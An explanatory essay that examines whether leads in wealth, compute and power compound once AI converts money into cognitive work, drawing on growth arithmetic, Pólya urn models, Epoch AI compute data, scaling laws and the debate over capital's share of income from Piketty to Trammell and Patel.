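# Whether power advantages compound once AI converts wealth into capability

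## What it means for a lead to compound

A lead in wealth or power compounds when being ahead makes an actor grow faster than the actors behind, so the ratio between them keeps rising. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. Two savers who earn the same rate of compound interest both get richer, but the one who began with twice as much always has twice as much, so that saver's lead does not compound.

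Until now, a rich actor who wanted something large done had to persuade a great many people to do it. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. If computing hardware and AI systems can do much of that work, money turns into capability more directly, and the capability can earn more money. It is not obvious whether this loop widens leads or only keeps everyone competing. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) frames the question as whether leads limit or reinforce themselves, and uses the title phrase for a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

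Whether a lead compounds can differ for people, firms and states. Suppose that one AI company is far ahead, and then four rivals in the same country catch up. The company has lost its lead, but the country's lead over other countries may have grown, since it now has five strong companies instead of one. The founder's fortune may also have grown, if the founder sold shares early and invested the money broadly. So evidence that firms lose their leads is not enough to show that their owners or home states lose theirs.

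### Ratios, gaps and shares

A lead, or gap, is how far one actor is ahead of another in wealth, capability or compute (the hardware and processing used to train and run AI systems). It can be a difference or a ratio, and the two often move in opposite directions, so below, a lead means a ratio unless the text says otherwise.

If two actors start with 100 and 50 and both grow by 5% a year, after twenty years they have about 265 and 133. The difference has risen from 50 to 133, but the ratio is still 2. If the leader grows by 7% instead, the ratio rises by about 1.9% a year (1.07/1.05) and doubles roughly every 37 years. This movement of the ratio away from one is called divergence. The actors converge, meaning the ratio moves towards one, if both grow by 5% and the follower also closes a tenth of the remaining difference by copying at the start of each year. The ratio then falls to 1.21 after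 ten years and 1.06 after twenty.

Strictly speaking, a lead compounds only if the leader's edge in growth rate depends on the size of the lead. In the 7% and 5% case, the two sides diverge, but the edge stays at two points however large the lead gets, and it might come from thrift or talent rather than from being ahead. The table below adds a case in which the leader starts with the same two-point edge and the edge grows with the lead.

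| How the two actors grow | Ratio at start | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years | Leader's share of the pair after 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both by 5% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Leader 7%, follower 5% | 2 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 89% |
| Same edge at first, growing with the lead | 2 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 208 | 99.5% |
| Both by 5%, follower copies a tenth of the difference | 2 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
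| Leader 7%, follower 5% and copies a tenth of the difference | 2 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 54% |

For the first 25 years, the steady edge and the growing edge are hard to tell apart. After 75 years, the leader with the steady edge is eight times as rich as its follower, and the leader with the growing edge is two hundred times as rich. In the last row, the ratio levels off at 1.19 because the follower's continual copying cancels the leader's permanent growth advantage. This is a steady state, a distribution whose shape no longer changes. In a larger population, families can still change places a good deal in a steady state. For example, the richest tenth might always hold half of all wealth while the families in it change.

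The last column bears on the confusing claim that a lead can grow "without bound". The ratio between two actors has no upper limit, but the leader's share of their total can't exceed 100%. A ratio of 9 gives the leader 90% of the total and a ratio of 99 gives 99%, so any further increase in the ratio can add at most one percentage point to the leader's share. Someone who says that a lead will grow without limit and someone who says that it must level off may be describing the same two actors, one by ratio and the other by share.

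How far a lead compounds also depends heavily on how much faster the leader grows. Hadshar describes a scenario of "outgrowing the world", in which an actor with a monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than everyone else for long enough to end up with more than 99% of resources. She calls this reasoning naive and then lists complications. By her figures, no country today earns more than a quarter of world output. Even without the complications, a country that began with a quarter and grew by 7% a year, against 5% for the rest, would need about 300 years to reach 99%. If it grew by 30% a year instead, it would need 27. Nearly all the disagreement about this scenario is therefore over whether AI could produce so large a difference in growth, and how long that difference could last once others started copying.

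### Feedback minus leakage

All of these cases follow from one rule, which is easier to write with logarithms. Let the log gap be the natural logarithm of the ratio. It is zero when the two actors are level, and it rises by 0.69 each time the ratio doubles. Then:

yearly change in the log gap = (reinforcement − leakage) × log gap

Reinforcement is the extra growth that the leader gets from being ahead, per unit of log gap, such as better returns on a larger fortune or profits that pay for the next round of hardware. Leakage is the catching-up that the same gap makes possible, because the follower can copy, hire away staff, buy what the leader sells or join with others. The net rate is reinforcement minus leakage. The lead compounds if this rate is positive and fades if it is negative, and a larger rate in either direction makes the change faster. In the table's third row the net rate is 2.7%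 a year, so about every 25 years the log gap doubles and the ratio squares, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256.

Two refinements matter in practice. Some growth advantages have nothing to do with the lead, such as a higher savings rate or a run of luck, and these add a constant to the right-hand side. Where leakage wins, a constant advantage leaves the leader permanently ahead by a fixed ratio, as in the last row of the table. (Luck can also spread fortunes apart with no feedback at all, which makes the random growth of fortunes a subject of its own.)

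The rates of reinforcement and leakage can also change with the size of the lead. A competition authority that ignores a firm with 20% of a market may sue one with 70%, so leakage can jump just when reinforcement looks unstoppable. The lead then settles at the size where the two rates balance. If instead a firm needs some minimum scale before it can afford to train a leading AI model, small leads shrink and large ones keep growing. The net rate measured at today's gap is therefore weak evidence of the net rate at a gap ten times as large.

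### The Matthew effect

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) gives the best-known account of reinforcement. It drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work, especially when the two write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. Merton noted that the laureates had no reason to complain, since they benefited from this pattern. He named it after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more.

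Credit brings a scientist better equipment and better students, which help to produce the next recognised result. Merton called the general principle cumulative advantage, in which "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". His claim is about ratios, so the poor may gain in absolute terms and still fall behind. As evidence that this happens to institutions too, he reported that six American universities produced 22% of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctoral graduates who went on to win Nobel prizes. Sociologists have since applied the idea to schooling, careers and family wealth, though not always with the same meaning. Some use the term for any inequality that grows over time, while others require that past success itself causes later success, and only this stricter sense amounts to compounding.

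Merton did not think the process continued forever. Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he asked why Harvard, Columbia and the Rockefeller, despite their age and wealth, had only a third of the American laureates rather than nearly all of them. He offered some answers, which he called speculation. Gifted young researchers may not want to work in the shadow of gifted older ones. A rich university has to spread its money over many departments, so a poorer one can put everything into a single field and win there. Governments under democratic pressure deliberately spread research money more widely. Each of these is a form of leakage that grows stronger as the leader gets further ahead. He also admitted that nobody had studied such forces systematically in science, so his essay establishes that the gaps stopped short of monopoly but doesn't establish why.

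### Why reinforcement need not end in monopoly

A process in which success makes further success more likely need not end with one winner. The Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory, starts with one red and one black ball. Each ball drawn at random is returned together with another of the same colour, and the draws continue indefinitely. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Yet Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share of red balls always settles at some value, and that every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The leading colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls in only a fifth of cases, and with less than 75% in half of them.

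Early draws decide the outcome, because the first new ball moves the red share from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a thousandth. For the same reason, the red share hardly changes in an urn that starts with many balls. With 100 red balls and 50 black at the start, Pemantle's formula gives a final red share of 67% on average, and nearly always between 59% and 74%. The two-to-one lead neither compounds nor fades, because a colour with twice as many balls is drawn twice as often, so both colours grow at the same expected rate. In terms of the rule above, the net feedback on the log gap is zero.

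For a monopoly the feedback has to be stronger than proportional. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, treat the balls as customers and let the attractiveness of a firm with k customers be k raised to some power β. Suppose that two otherwise identical firms have 100 and 50 customers:

- If β is 2, the larger firm wins the next customer with a chance of 80%, which is more than its present share of 67%, so its share tends to rise. In the long run one firm wins every customer except a finite number.
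- If β is 1, the chance is 67%, equal to the share. This is the ordinary urn, with lasting and arbitrary shares.
- If β is 1/2, the chance is 59%. Being large still helps, but by less than it takes to hold the position, and the firms drift towards equal shares whatever their starting point.

So "success breeds success" is true in all three cases, yet the result can be monopoly, a stable division or equality. The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback, which Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede one can barely measure in real markets. The economist Brian Arthur had already applied this kind of reasoning to rival technologies in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which showed that where adoption makes a technology more attractive, small accidents need not average out and can fix the path of market shares, so the winner need not be the best technology.

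An urn can model leakage too. In a version devised by the mathematician Bernard Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a few of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the shares end up equal even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour for every one of the other. Followers therefore catch up eventually, but this can take too long to help anyone alive. At 1,000 to 1, the number of draws has to multiply by about 10<sup>150</sup> before the expected distance from equality halves, compared with 32 at 9 to 1.

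### What counts as evidence

Observing that gaps widen over time is not enough to show that a lead compounds. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records*, proved that draws from a Pólya urn, where each success makes another more likely, have the same statistics as a process with no feedback, where each actor has a fixed but hidden talent and succeeds at that rate for life. No test on the record of successes can distinguish the two, however long the record is or however many actors it covers. They also proved that for any model of fixed talent there is a model of pure path dependence with the same predictions, and that the reverse holds if the effect of talent may vary over time.

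A fortune that outgrows others for forty years is equally consistent with compounding and with an unusually able investor. Telling the two apart requires evidence that wealth itself raises returns, such as whether people who receive a windfall by lottery go on to earn higher returns than people who do not. Even in a setting as narrow as basketball, sociologists are still arguing in *Sociological Science* over whether players win All-Star places partly because they won them before.

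Power is harder to measure than wealth, which has a common unit and can be added up across holders. Power is a relation between actors, so it depends on what others want and how they respond, and it often shows only when somebody resists. The evidence therefore rests on proxies, each with a known weakness.

- Income and wealth are the best recorded, but they count resources and leave out whether the owner can turn them into anything. Hadshar's survey of the present gives the three richest men over $1 trillion between them, and also finds global income inequality falling.
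- Compute is a physical quantity that one can count in chips or megawatts. The owner of the chips may not be the one who uses them, though, and efficient software can make up for a shortage.
- Policy outcomes come closest to power itself. Their weakness is that rich and poor citizens often want the same law, so a law that the rich favoured is not by itself a sign of their influence.

Scores on tests of AI capability need the most care, because the scale is arbitrary. If a leading model goes from 80% to 98% on a test while its follower goes from 40% to 90%, the ratio of their scores falls from 2 to 1.09, which is convergence. But the follower used to make three times as many mistakes as the leader and now makes five times as many, which is divergence. The choice between the two measures depends on whether a user cares more about the tasks that now work or the ones that still fail.

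## How compute turns money into cognitive work

Anyone who wants cognitive work from AI has to pay for a model and for running it. To make the model, a developer buys or rents specialised chips, puts them in data centres, powers them and trains the model on large amounts of data. The finished model is a computer file. Running it, which engineers call inference, takes the same kind of chips, and a large data centre can run thousands of copies at once, each writing code, reading contracts or answering customers. An agent is a copy that works through a long task by itself, using software tools.

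The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ended 2025 with computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip). OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. About half of its compute that year went to research and training, and the other half served around a billion users.

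A developer pays to train a model once, however much people use it, but the cost of running the model grows with use. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each hour that a copy works costs another $1. If customers use a million hours, the developer spends an average of $1,001 per hour. If they use a billion, the average falls to $2. So only a few companies can afford to make a leading model, but anyone with a few dollars can rent one for a while.

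### What money could not hire

L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that factories are easy to buy but the best human work is hard to buy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) An employer who knows little about a field can't tell who is good at it. Very able people are rare, and many care more about a mission or a craft than about pay. New staff take years to train, large organisations need layers of managers, and employees can refuse an order or leave.

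His main example is Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and has nearly as many employees, yet trails far behind it. This example is weaker than it looks. A reader on LessWrong, a forum that also carried the essay, objected that SpaceX has never had less money than Blue Origin, since it also had investors, development contracts and income. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a newer case. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to get the AI researcher Noam Shazeer back. Less than two years later, it cut the computing power of one of his teams, and he left for OpenAI.

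L Rudolf L expects these obstacles to disappear once AI can do most of the work that people now do for pay. A buyer who can't judge talent can still copy a model that has proved itself, and so can everyone else with enough money for chips. Competition between copies pushes the price down. The model also does whatever work the buyer wants, at least within the limits of its safety training. A venture capital fund could pay for hundreds of start-ups run by AI without looking for a single founder. He concludes that people who hold substantial capital when this begins will have a permanent advantage, because upstarts will no longer have any talent that money can't match. (Inequality between people is not his main worry, though. He cares more that governments and companies would lose their reasons to look after people whose work they no longer need.)

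Even if all of this is right, it shows only that leads would stop fading, not that they would compound. Talented outsiders have been one reason leads fade, and cheap copies of the best worker would remove it. But an actor with twice as much money as a rival would get twice as many copies, so the ratio between them would stay at two. L Rudolf L himself describes the result as a static society.

A second reader on the forum doubted even this much, pointing out that companies with a hundred times the capital don't reliably beat upstarts today. The reader's example was Google, which had more data, chips, customers and cash than its rivals and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. The example still mostly holds. Google now owns more AI compute than anyone else in the world, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google DeepMind seemed to be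 behind those two companies in coding by agents. So owning chips doesn't currently put a company in the lead by itself. This is weaker evidence against L Rudolf L's forecast, which is about a time when building and directing AI no longer takes talented people.

### More work or better work

Money can buy more agents or better ones, and the returns are very different. At a fixed price, twice the budget buys twice the agent-hours, which doubles the output if the work divides easily, as with translating a thousand letters.

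Extra agents can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts produce at least one success 89% of the time, and ninety more can add at most the remaining 11 percentage points. This assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer, which a computer can do for a formal proof but which is hard to do for a proposed merger.

Making the model itself better is much more expensive. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how training compute affects prediction loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When neither data nor model size held the model back, they found that:

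loss ∝ compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of only 11%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. The exponent describes the models and training methods of 2020 and may not hold for others.

Prediction loss also doesn't measure usefulness. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. If an 11% lower loss also meant 11% fewer mistakes, which it might not, the agent would complete the task 41% of the time. The relative gain would be larger on longer tasks.

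Developers have kept paying for these returns. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Developers can also improve models without adding compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that does about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. The report credits this to trimming and cleaning the training data.

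The returns to running models have also improved recently. According to a data insight listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on a chip's memory and on communication between chips, which operations per second don't measure. Anyone who compares two actors by raw compute may therefore misjudge how much agent work each can do.

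### What an hour of agent work costs

A recent contract lets us compare the cost of agent work with human wages. Business Standard's *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord* reports that Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and the equipment around them. That is about $8,400 per chip per month, or $11.50 an hour.

Suppose an employee costs $50 an hour, and an agent occupies one of these chips for an hour to attempt a job that would take the employee an hour. (This is only a rough guide, since one chip often serves many users at once and a large model may need several chips.) The chip costs $11.50, less than a quarter of the employee's cost. If the employee also needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, that adds $12.50, bringing the cost of an attempt to $24. If the agent succeeds half the time, each completed job takes two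 attempts on average and costs $48, compared with $50 for the employee to do it.

| | Chip, per attempt | Check, per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $11.50 | $12.50 | 50% | $48 |
| Chip-hour 90% cheaper | $1.15 | $12.50 | 50% | $27 |
| Agent more reliable | $11.50 | $12.50 | 90% | $27 |
| Both | $1.15 | $12.50 | 90% | $15 |

In this example, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% saves as much as a 90% fall in the price of compute. At a 50% success rate, each job would still cost $25 in human checking even if compute were free. Prices per hour or per word of output can therefore fall much faster than the price of finished work.

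Work that only people can do also limits how much speed money can buy. Suppose a project requires 1,000 hours of work. Agents can divide 900 of those hours among themselves, but one person has to do the other 100. Ten agents finish their part in 90 hours, so the project takes 190 hours. A hundred agents finish theirs in 9 hours, so it takes 109. An actor who pays for ten times as many agents therefore finishes only about 1.7 times as fast.

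It is unclear how long such bottlenecks last. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from data that the economy produces as it works. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people falls slowly, even if it eventually reaches zero. AI could do the remaining tasks, but compute is expensive enough that it is cheaper to have people do them. If capital can accumulate, growth in the model becomes explosive. The slow decline therefore depends on the assumption that capital is fixed, but rich actors would be accumulating it.

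The bottleneck could also move to hardware. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that once AI can do all essential tasks, the scarcest input will be the machines it runs on, meaning compute and robots. This would be worse for followers, because people can sell their labour to anyone, while the owner of a scarce machine can keep it or demand a high rent.

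### Why a lead in compute wears off

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of AI that reaches a given score on standard tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget can buy what the leader has today in 1 to 1.4 years. An actor with a hundredth of the budget can do so in 2 to 2.9 years, which is only twice as long even though the budget gap is ten times larger.

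Falling AI prices help followers reach fixed thresholds of capability, but they don't remove the leader's advantage. The leader also pays the lower prices, so an actor with ten times the money can still buy ten times the agent-hours. By the time the follower has bought today's best model, the leader has a better one. Still, a small law firm that needs a model to read contracts reliably gains a great deal once it can afford one, and it may not care that a richer firm has a more capable model.

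Hardware also loses value. Epoch AI reports that the computing power a dollar buys has historically risen by about 30% a year. At that rate, the same money buys 3.7 times as much after five years, so a five-year-old chip is worth at most about 27% of its original price, even if it has never broken down and uses no more electricity than a new one.

An owner's share of the world's compute falls even faster, because the total is growing and roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling, a company with 25% of the total that stopped buying would have 8% after one year and 3% after two. Unlike a large landowner, the leader in compute therefore has to keep buying every year to keep its lead. Whether AI brings in enough revenue to pay for this belongs with the discussion of the race between AI developers.

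At the moment, scarcity is hiding the loss of value, because an old chip can earn more than before when customers want more computing than the industry can supply. The H100 dates from 2022, but the cost of renting one on a yearly contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis cited in the Hindustan Times article. In May 2026, Epoch AI looked at the market more broadly and put the rise that year at about 30%.

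Several bottlenecks limit the supply of compute. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain in the supply chain for processors, memory and the advanced packaging that joins them. Data centres take years to build, and regulation and local opposition delay them further.

Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. All except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so the other four have turned to borrowing and selling shares.

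These limits slow the growth of total compute, but they don't necessarily shrink anyone's lead. A shortage can help the richest actors even as it holds back their plans, because suppliers can choose their customers when chips are scarce. Suppliers now ask for multi-year contracts and larger down payments, which big companies can manage more easily than start-ups can. Some start-ups have turned to unreliable providers out of desperation.

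The world's total AI compute limits how long the leading AI companies can keep growing faster than everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

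### Who owns compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Ownership became more concentrated over those seven quarters, but that is too short a time to establish a trend.

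The picture changes if one asks who uses the compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Where most of it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
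| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

OpenAI owned almost none of these chips, yet it probably used slightly more compute than DeepMind, whose parent company owned the most in the world. The estimated ranges for the two overlap so much that their order could easily be reversed. The first-ranked developer's estimated compute was just under three times that of the fifth. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, customers running open models and other uses.

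Competitors also rent to each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of the data centres that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built to train its own models, along with part of another. Google has a quarter of the world's chips but is still renting more from SpaceX. These deals spread compute to companies that couldn't build enough themselves. They also give the owner steady income from a rival's success, and the option of keeping the chips when the contract ends.

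The concentration is greater between countries. An October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Those shares are based on where the chips are located. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Smugglers may have brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the top of that range wouldn't bring China close to the American total.

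There is no comparable count of how many chips individual people own. Most of the large owners are listed companies, so the chips ultimately belong to their shareholders. Growiec and colleagues note that everyone has one brain, while share ownership in the United States has a Gini coefficient above 0.9. A coefficient of 0 means everyone owns the same amount, and 1 means one person owns everything. As work moves from brains to chips, the income from it would shift towards a much smaller group, unless wages or taxes offset this. How far it would shift depends on the capital share, which is the share of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers.

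### When the gap widens

Suppose two actors spend everything on compute and reinvest whatever it earns. The one with ten times the budget grows at a faster rate only if it earns more than ten times as much. If both buy ordinary agent-hours at the same price and sell the work in a large market, the richer one earns ten times as much, and the ratio between their budgets doesn't change. If good opportunities start to run out, or if people become the bottleneck, it earns less than ten times as much and the ratio falls.

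If they spend the money on training instead, the richer actor gets a model with an 11% lower loss, according to the 2020 formula. Its lead widens only if this modest advantage brings in more than ten times the income. That seems implausible for most office work, where customers will often accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price. But it is quite possible in contests where being slightly better wins nearly everything, such as trading on news, finding a flaw in a rival's software or patenting a drug first.

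The gap can also widen when building a model requires a minimum investment. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that the way developers now improve AI leads to concentration, because ever larger training runs require fixed investments that few companies can make. If a leading model costs $1 billion to train, a company with $2 billion can train one, but a company with a quarter as much money can't. This argument is much weaker for those who only want to use a leading model than for those who want to build one, as long as several owners will rent to them and compete on price.

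Much therefore depends on whether actors who don't own compute can still rent it. When there are spare chips and good open models, a poor actor can buy the same quality of work as a rich one, but fewer hours of it. In a shortage, the owners of compute serve themselves and their largest customers, and buyers who signed contracts early have the advantage. Countries face an extra risk because a foreign government can forbid companies on its territory to sell or rent compute abroad. The United States already restricts exports of some chips.

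## When returns to capital stop falling

As work moves from people to chips, the owners of chips gain only if each chip keeps earning well as the number of chips grows. Capital in general hasn't done this so far. A carpenter's second hammer is less useful than the first, and a tenth is nearly useless. Similarly, when the stock of machines grows faster than the workforce, each machine earns less, while each hour of work becomes more valuable because workers have more equipment to use.

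Adding machines can lower what each one earns, so owners as a group may gain or lose. When the number of machines doubles, the owners' total income rises 40% if each machine earns 30% less, but falls 20% if each earns 60% less.

### How easily machines replace workers

Which case applies depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift from workers to machines when workers become relatively more expensive. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes if the elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one.

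The usual formula for this is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

output per worker = [a × k<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here k is capital per worker, in units that make it 1 at the start, a is the weight of capital in production, and σ is the elasticity. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes k<sup>a</sup>.) If competition pays each machine and each worker what one more of them would add to output, then:

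capital income ÷ wage income = a/(1 − a) × k<sup>ρ</sup>

Suppose a is one third, so owners start with 33% of total income, half as much as workers. Capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ratio of owners' income to workers' income falls from 1/2 to 1/200, which leaves owners with 0.5% of the total. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 1/2, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 and owners get 83%.

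| Elasticity | Output per worker | Wage | Return on a unit of capital, compared with the start | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 4.6% | 33% |
| 2 | 16 times | 4 times | 40% | 83% |

Wages rise in every row, so a falling labour share doesn't by itself mean that workers get poorer. In the first row, people would stop accumulating capital long before they had a hundred times as much, because accumulation would push returns too low to make further saving worthwhile.

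In the last row, the return falls at first as capital grows, but never below a third of its starting value. If the return stays high enough to keep people investing, owners and workers diverge permanently. In the long run, wages then grow at about half the rate of capital income, say 5% a year against 10%. The gap between the two growth rates settles at a constant, so the owners' lead over workers diverges without compounding.

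### Piketty and the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the return on capital, r, usually exceeds the economy's growth rate, g. If r is 5% and g is 1%, an owner who reinvests a fifth of the return keeps pace with the economy. An owner who reinvests all of it doubles their fortune relative to average income every 18 years. Piketty inferred that inequality tends to rise across generations until a war or an heir's overspending interrupts it. He added that rich people save more and earn higher returns, which can also widen the gaps among owners.

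This inference requires the return on capital, r, to stay high as fortunes grow. If capital and labour are complements, saving by the rich pushes r down, so an r above the growth rate, g, today is weak evidence of what r will be after another century of accumulation. Piketty therefore needed an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and he believed history supported it.

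*Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Thomas Piketty was wrong to think capital's share of income has historically risen as capital accumulated. By their account, his only evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share fell in those years, when scarcity should have raised it. They suggest that the wars may have destroyed machines that workers still knew how to use, so rebuilding them didn't lower returns much, and note that both countries then regulated capital unusually heavily. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argued in 2014 that the pattern reverses after accounting for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods and excluding housing.

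Leaving out housing is reasonable when judging whether machines replace workers, because a house needs hardly any labour to produce its services, but less so when judging whether owners grow richer relative to everyone else, since rent is also income.

The broader evidence also goes against Piketty. Trammell and Patel cite Knoblach and colleagues' (2019) review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which robustly found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Growth in the richest economies has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas if machines could already operate without workers, capital could drive growth by itself and each technical advance could permanently raise the growth rate.

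All this evidence is about machines that needed people to build, run or repair them. The elasticity isn't fixed, so an estimate from 1961 or 2017 can't rule out a higher value later.

### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel expect that higher value to arrive with sufficiently advanced AI and robots. If machines can do everything that workers can, adding more machines no longer creates a shortage of workers to run them. Robots can build and operate more robots, so each new one stays useful, and falling returns no longer counteract accumulation. The share of income that goes to the robots' owners rises towards 100%.

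They define full automation as a state in which every product either needs no human labour or has a close substitute that needs none, and capital is abundant. Anything short of this could instead raise the labour share, because if AI makes most things cheap but people must still do some important work, spending shifts to that work. They make no claim about timing, but cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate for when machines will be able to do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058.

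Such a change would be drastic for people who live on wages. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. It would probably become even more unequal, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses would contribute little to an AI supply chain.

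With equal saving rates, equal returns, equal tax rates and no shocks, Trammell and Patel expect the coefficient to settle at some high level such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63. So the loss of labour's bargaining position would produce one large jump in inequality. For the gap to keep widening among owners, the richest would also have to save more or earn more than the rest. (Between countries, the same logic would remove the main source of catch-up growth, which is cheap labour waiting for better equipment.)

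### How far the capital share could rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks AI could plausibly make it easy to substitute capital for labour and so raise the capital share. He objects to the inference that the share will therefore reach 100%. That would require either that people have no comparative advantage in any task, or that capital grows faster than labour forever. Capital can grow forever only if the return on one more machine always covers depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5% a year.

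The formula above shows how this could stop the process. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital initially earns 60% a year before depreciation. The return can never fall below 20%. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want another 3%, investment must earn 33%. Capital stops growing at about nine and a half times its starting level, when its owners receive 61% of income. If machines lost only 10% a year, the required return would be 13%, below the 20% floor, and capital would never stop growing.

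A depreciation rate of 30% a year is realistic for AI chips, and Albrecht expects fast progress to keep it high. This depreciation makes machines a worse investment, even as the same progress lets them replace people.

Obsolescence can slow accumulation without necessarily ending it, because as the same capacity gets cheaper, it doesn't have to earn as much. If chip prices keep falling at their past rate, capacity that costs $100 today will cost about $27 in five years. If capacity must earn 33% of its price each year to be worth buying, it has to earn $33 a year now but only $9 then. This doesn't apply to machines that physically wear out, because a replacement costs as much as the original did.

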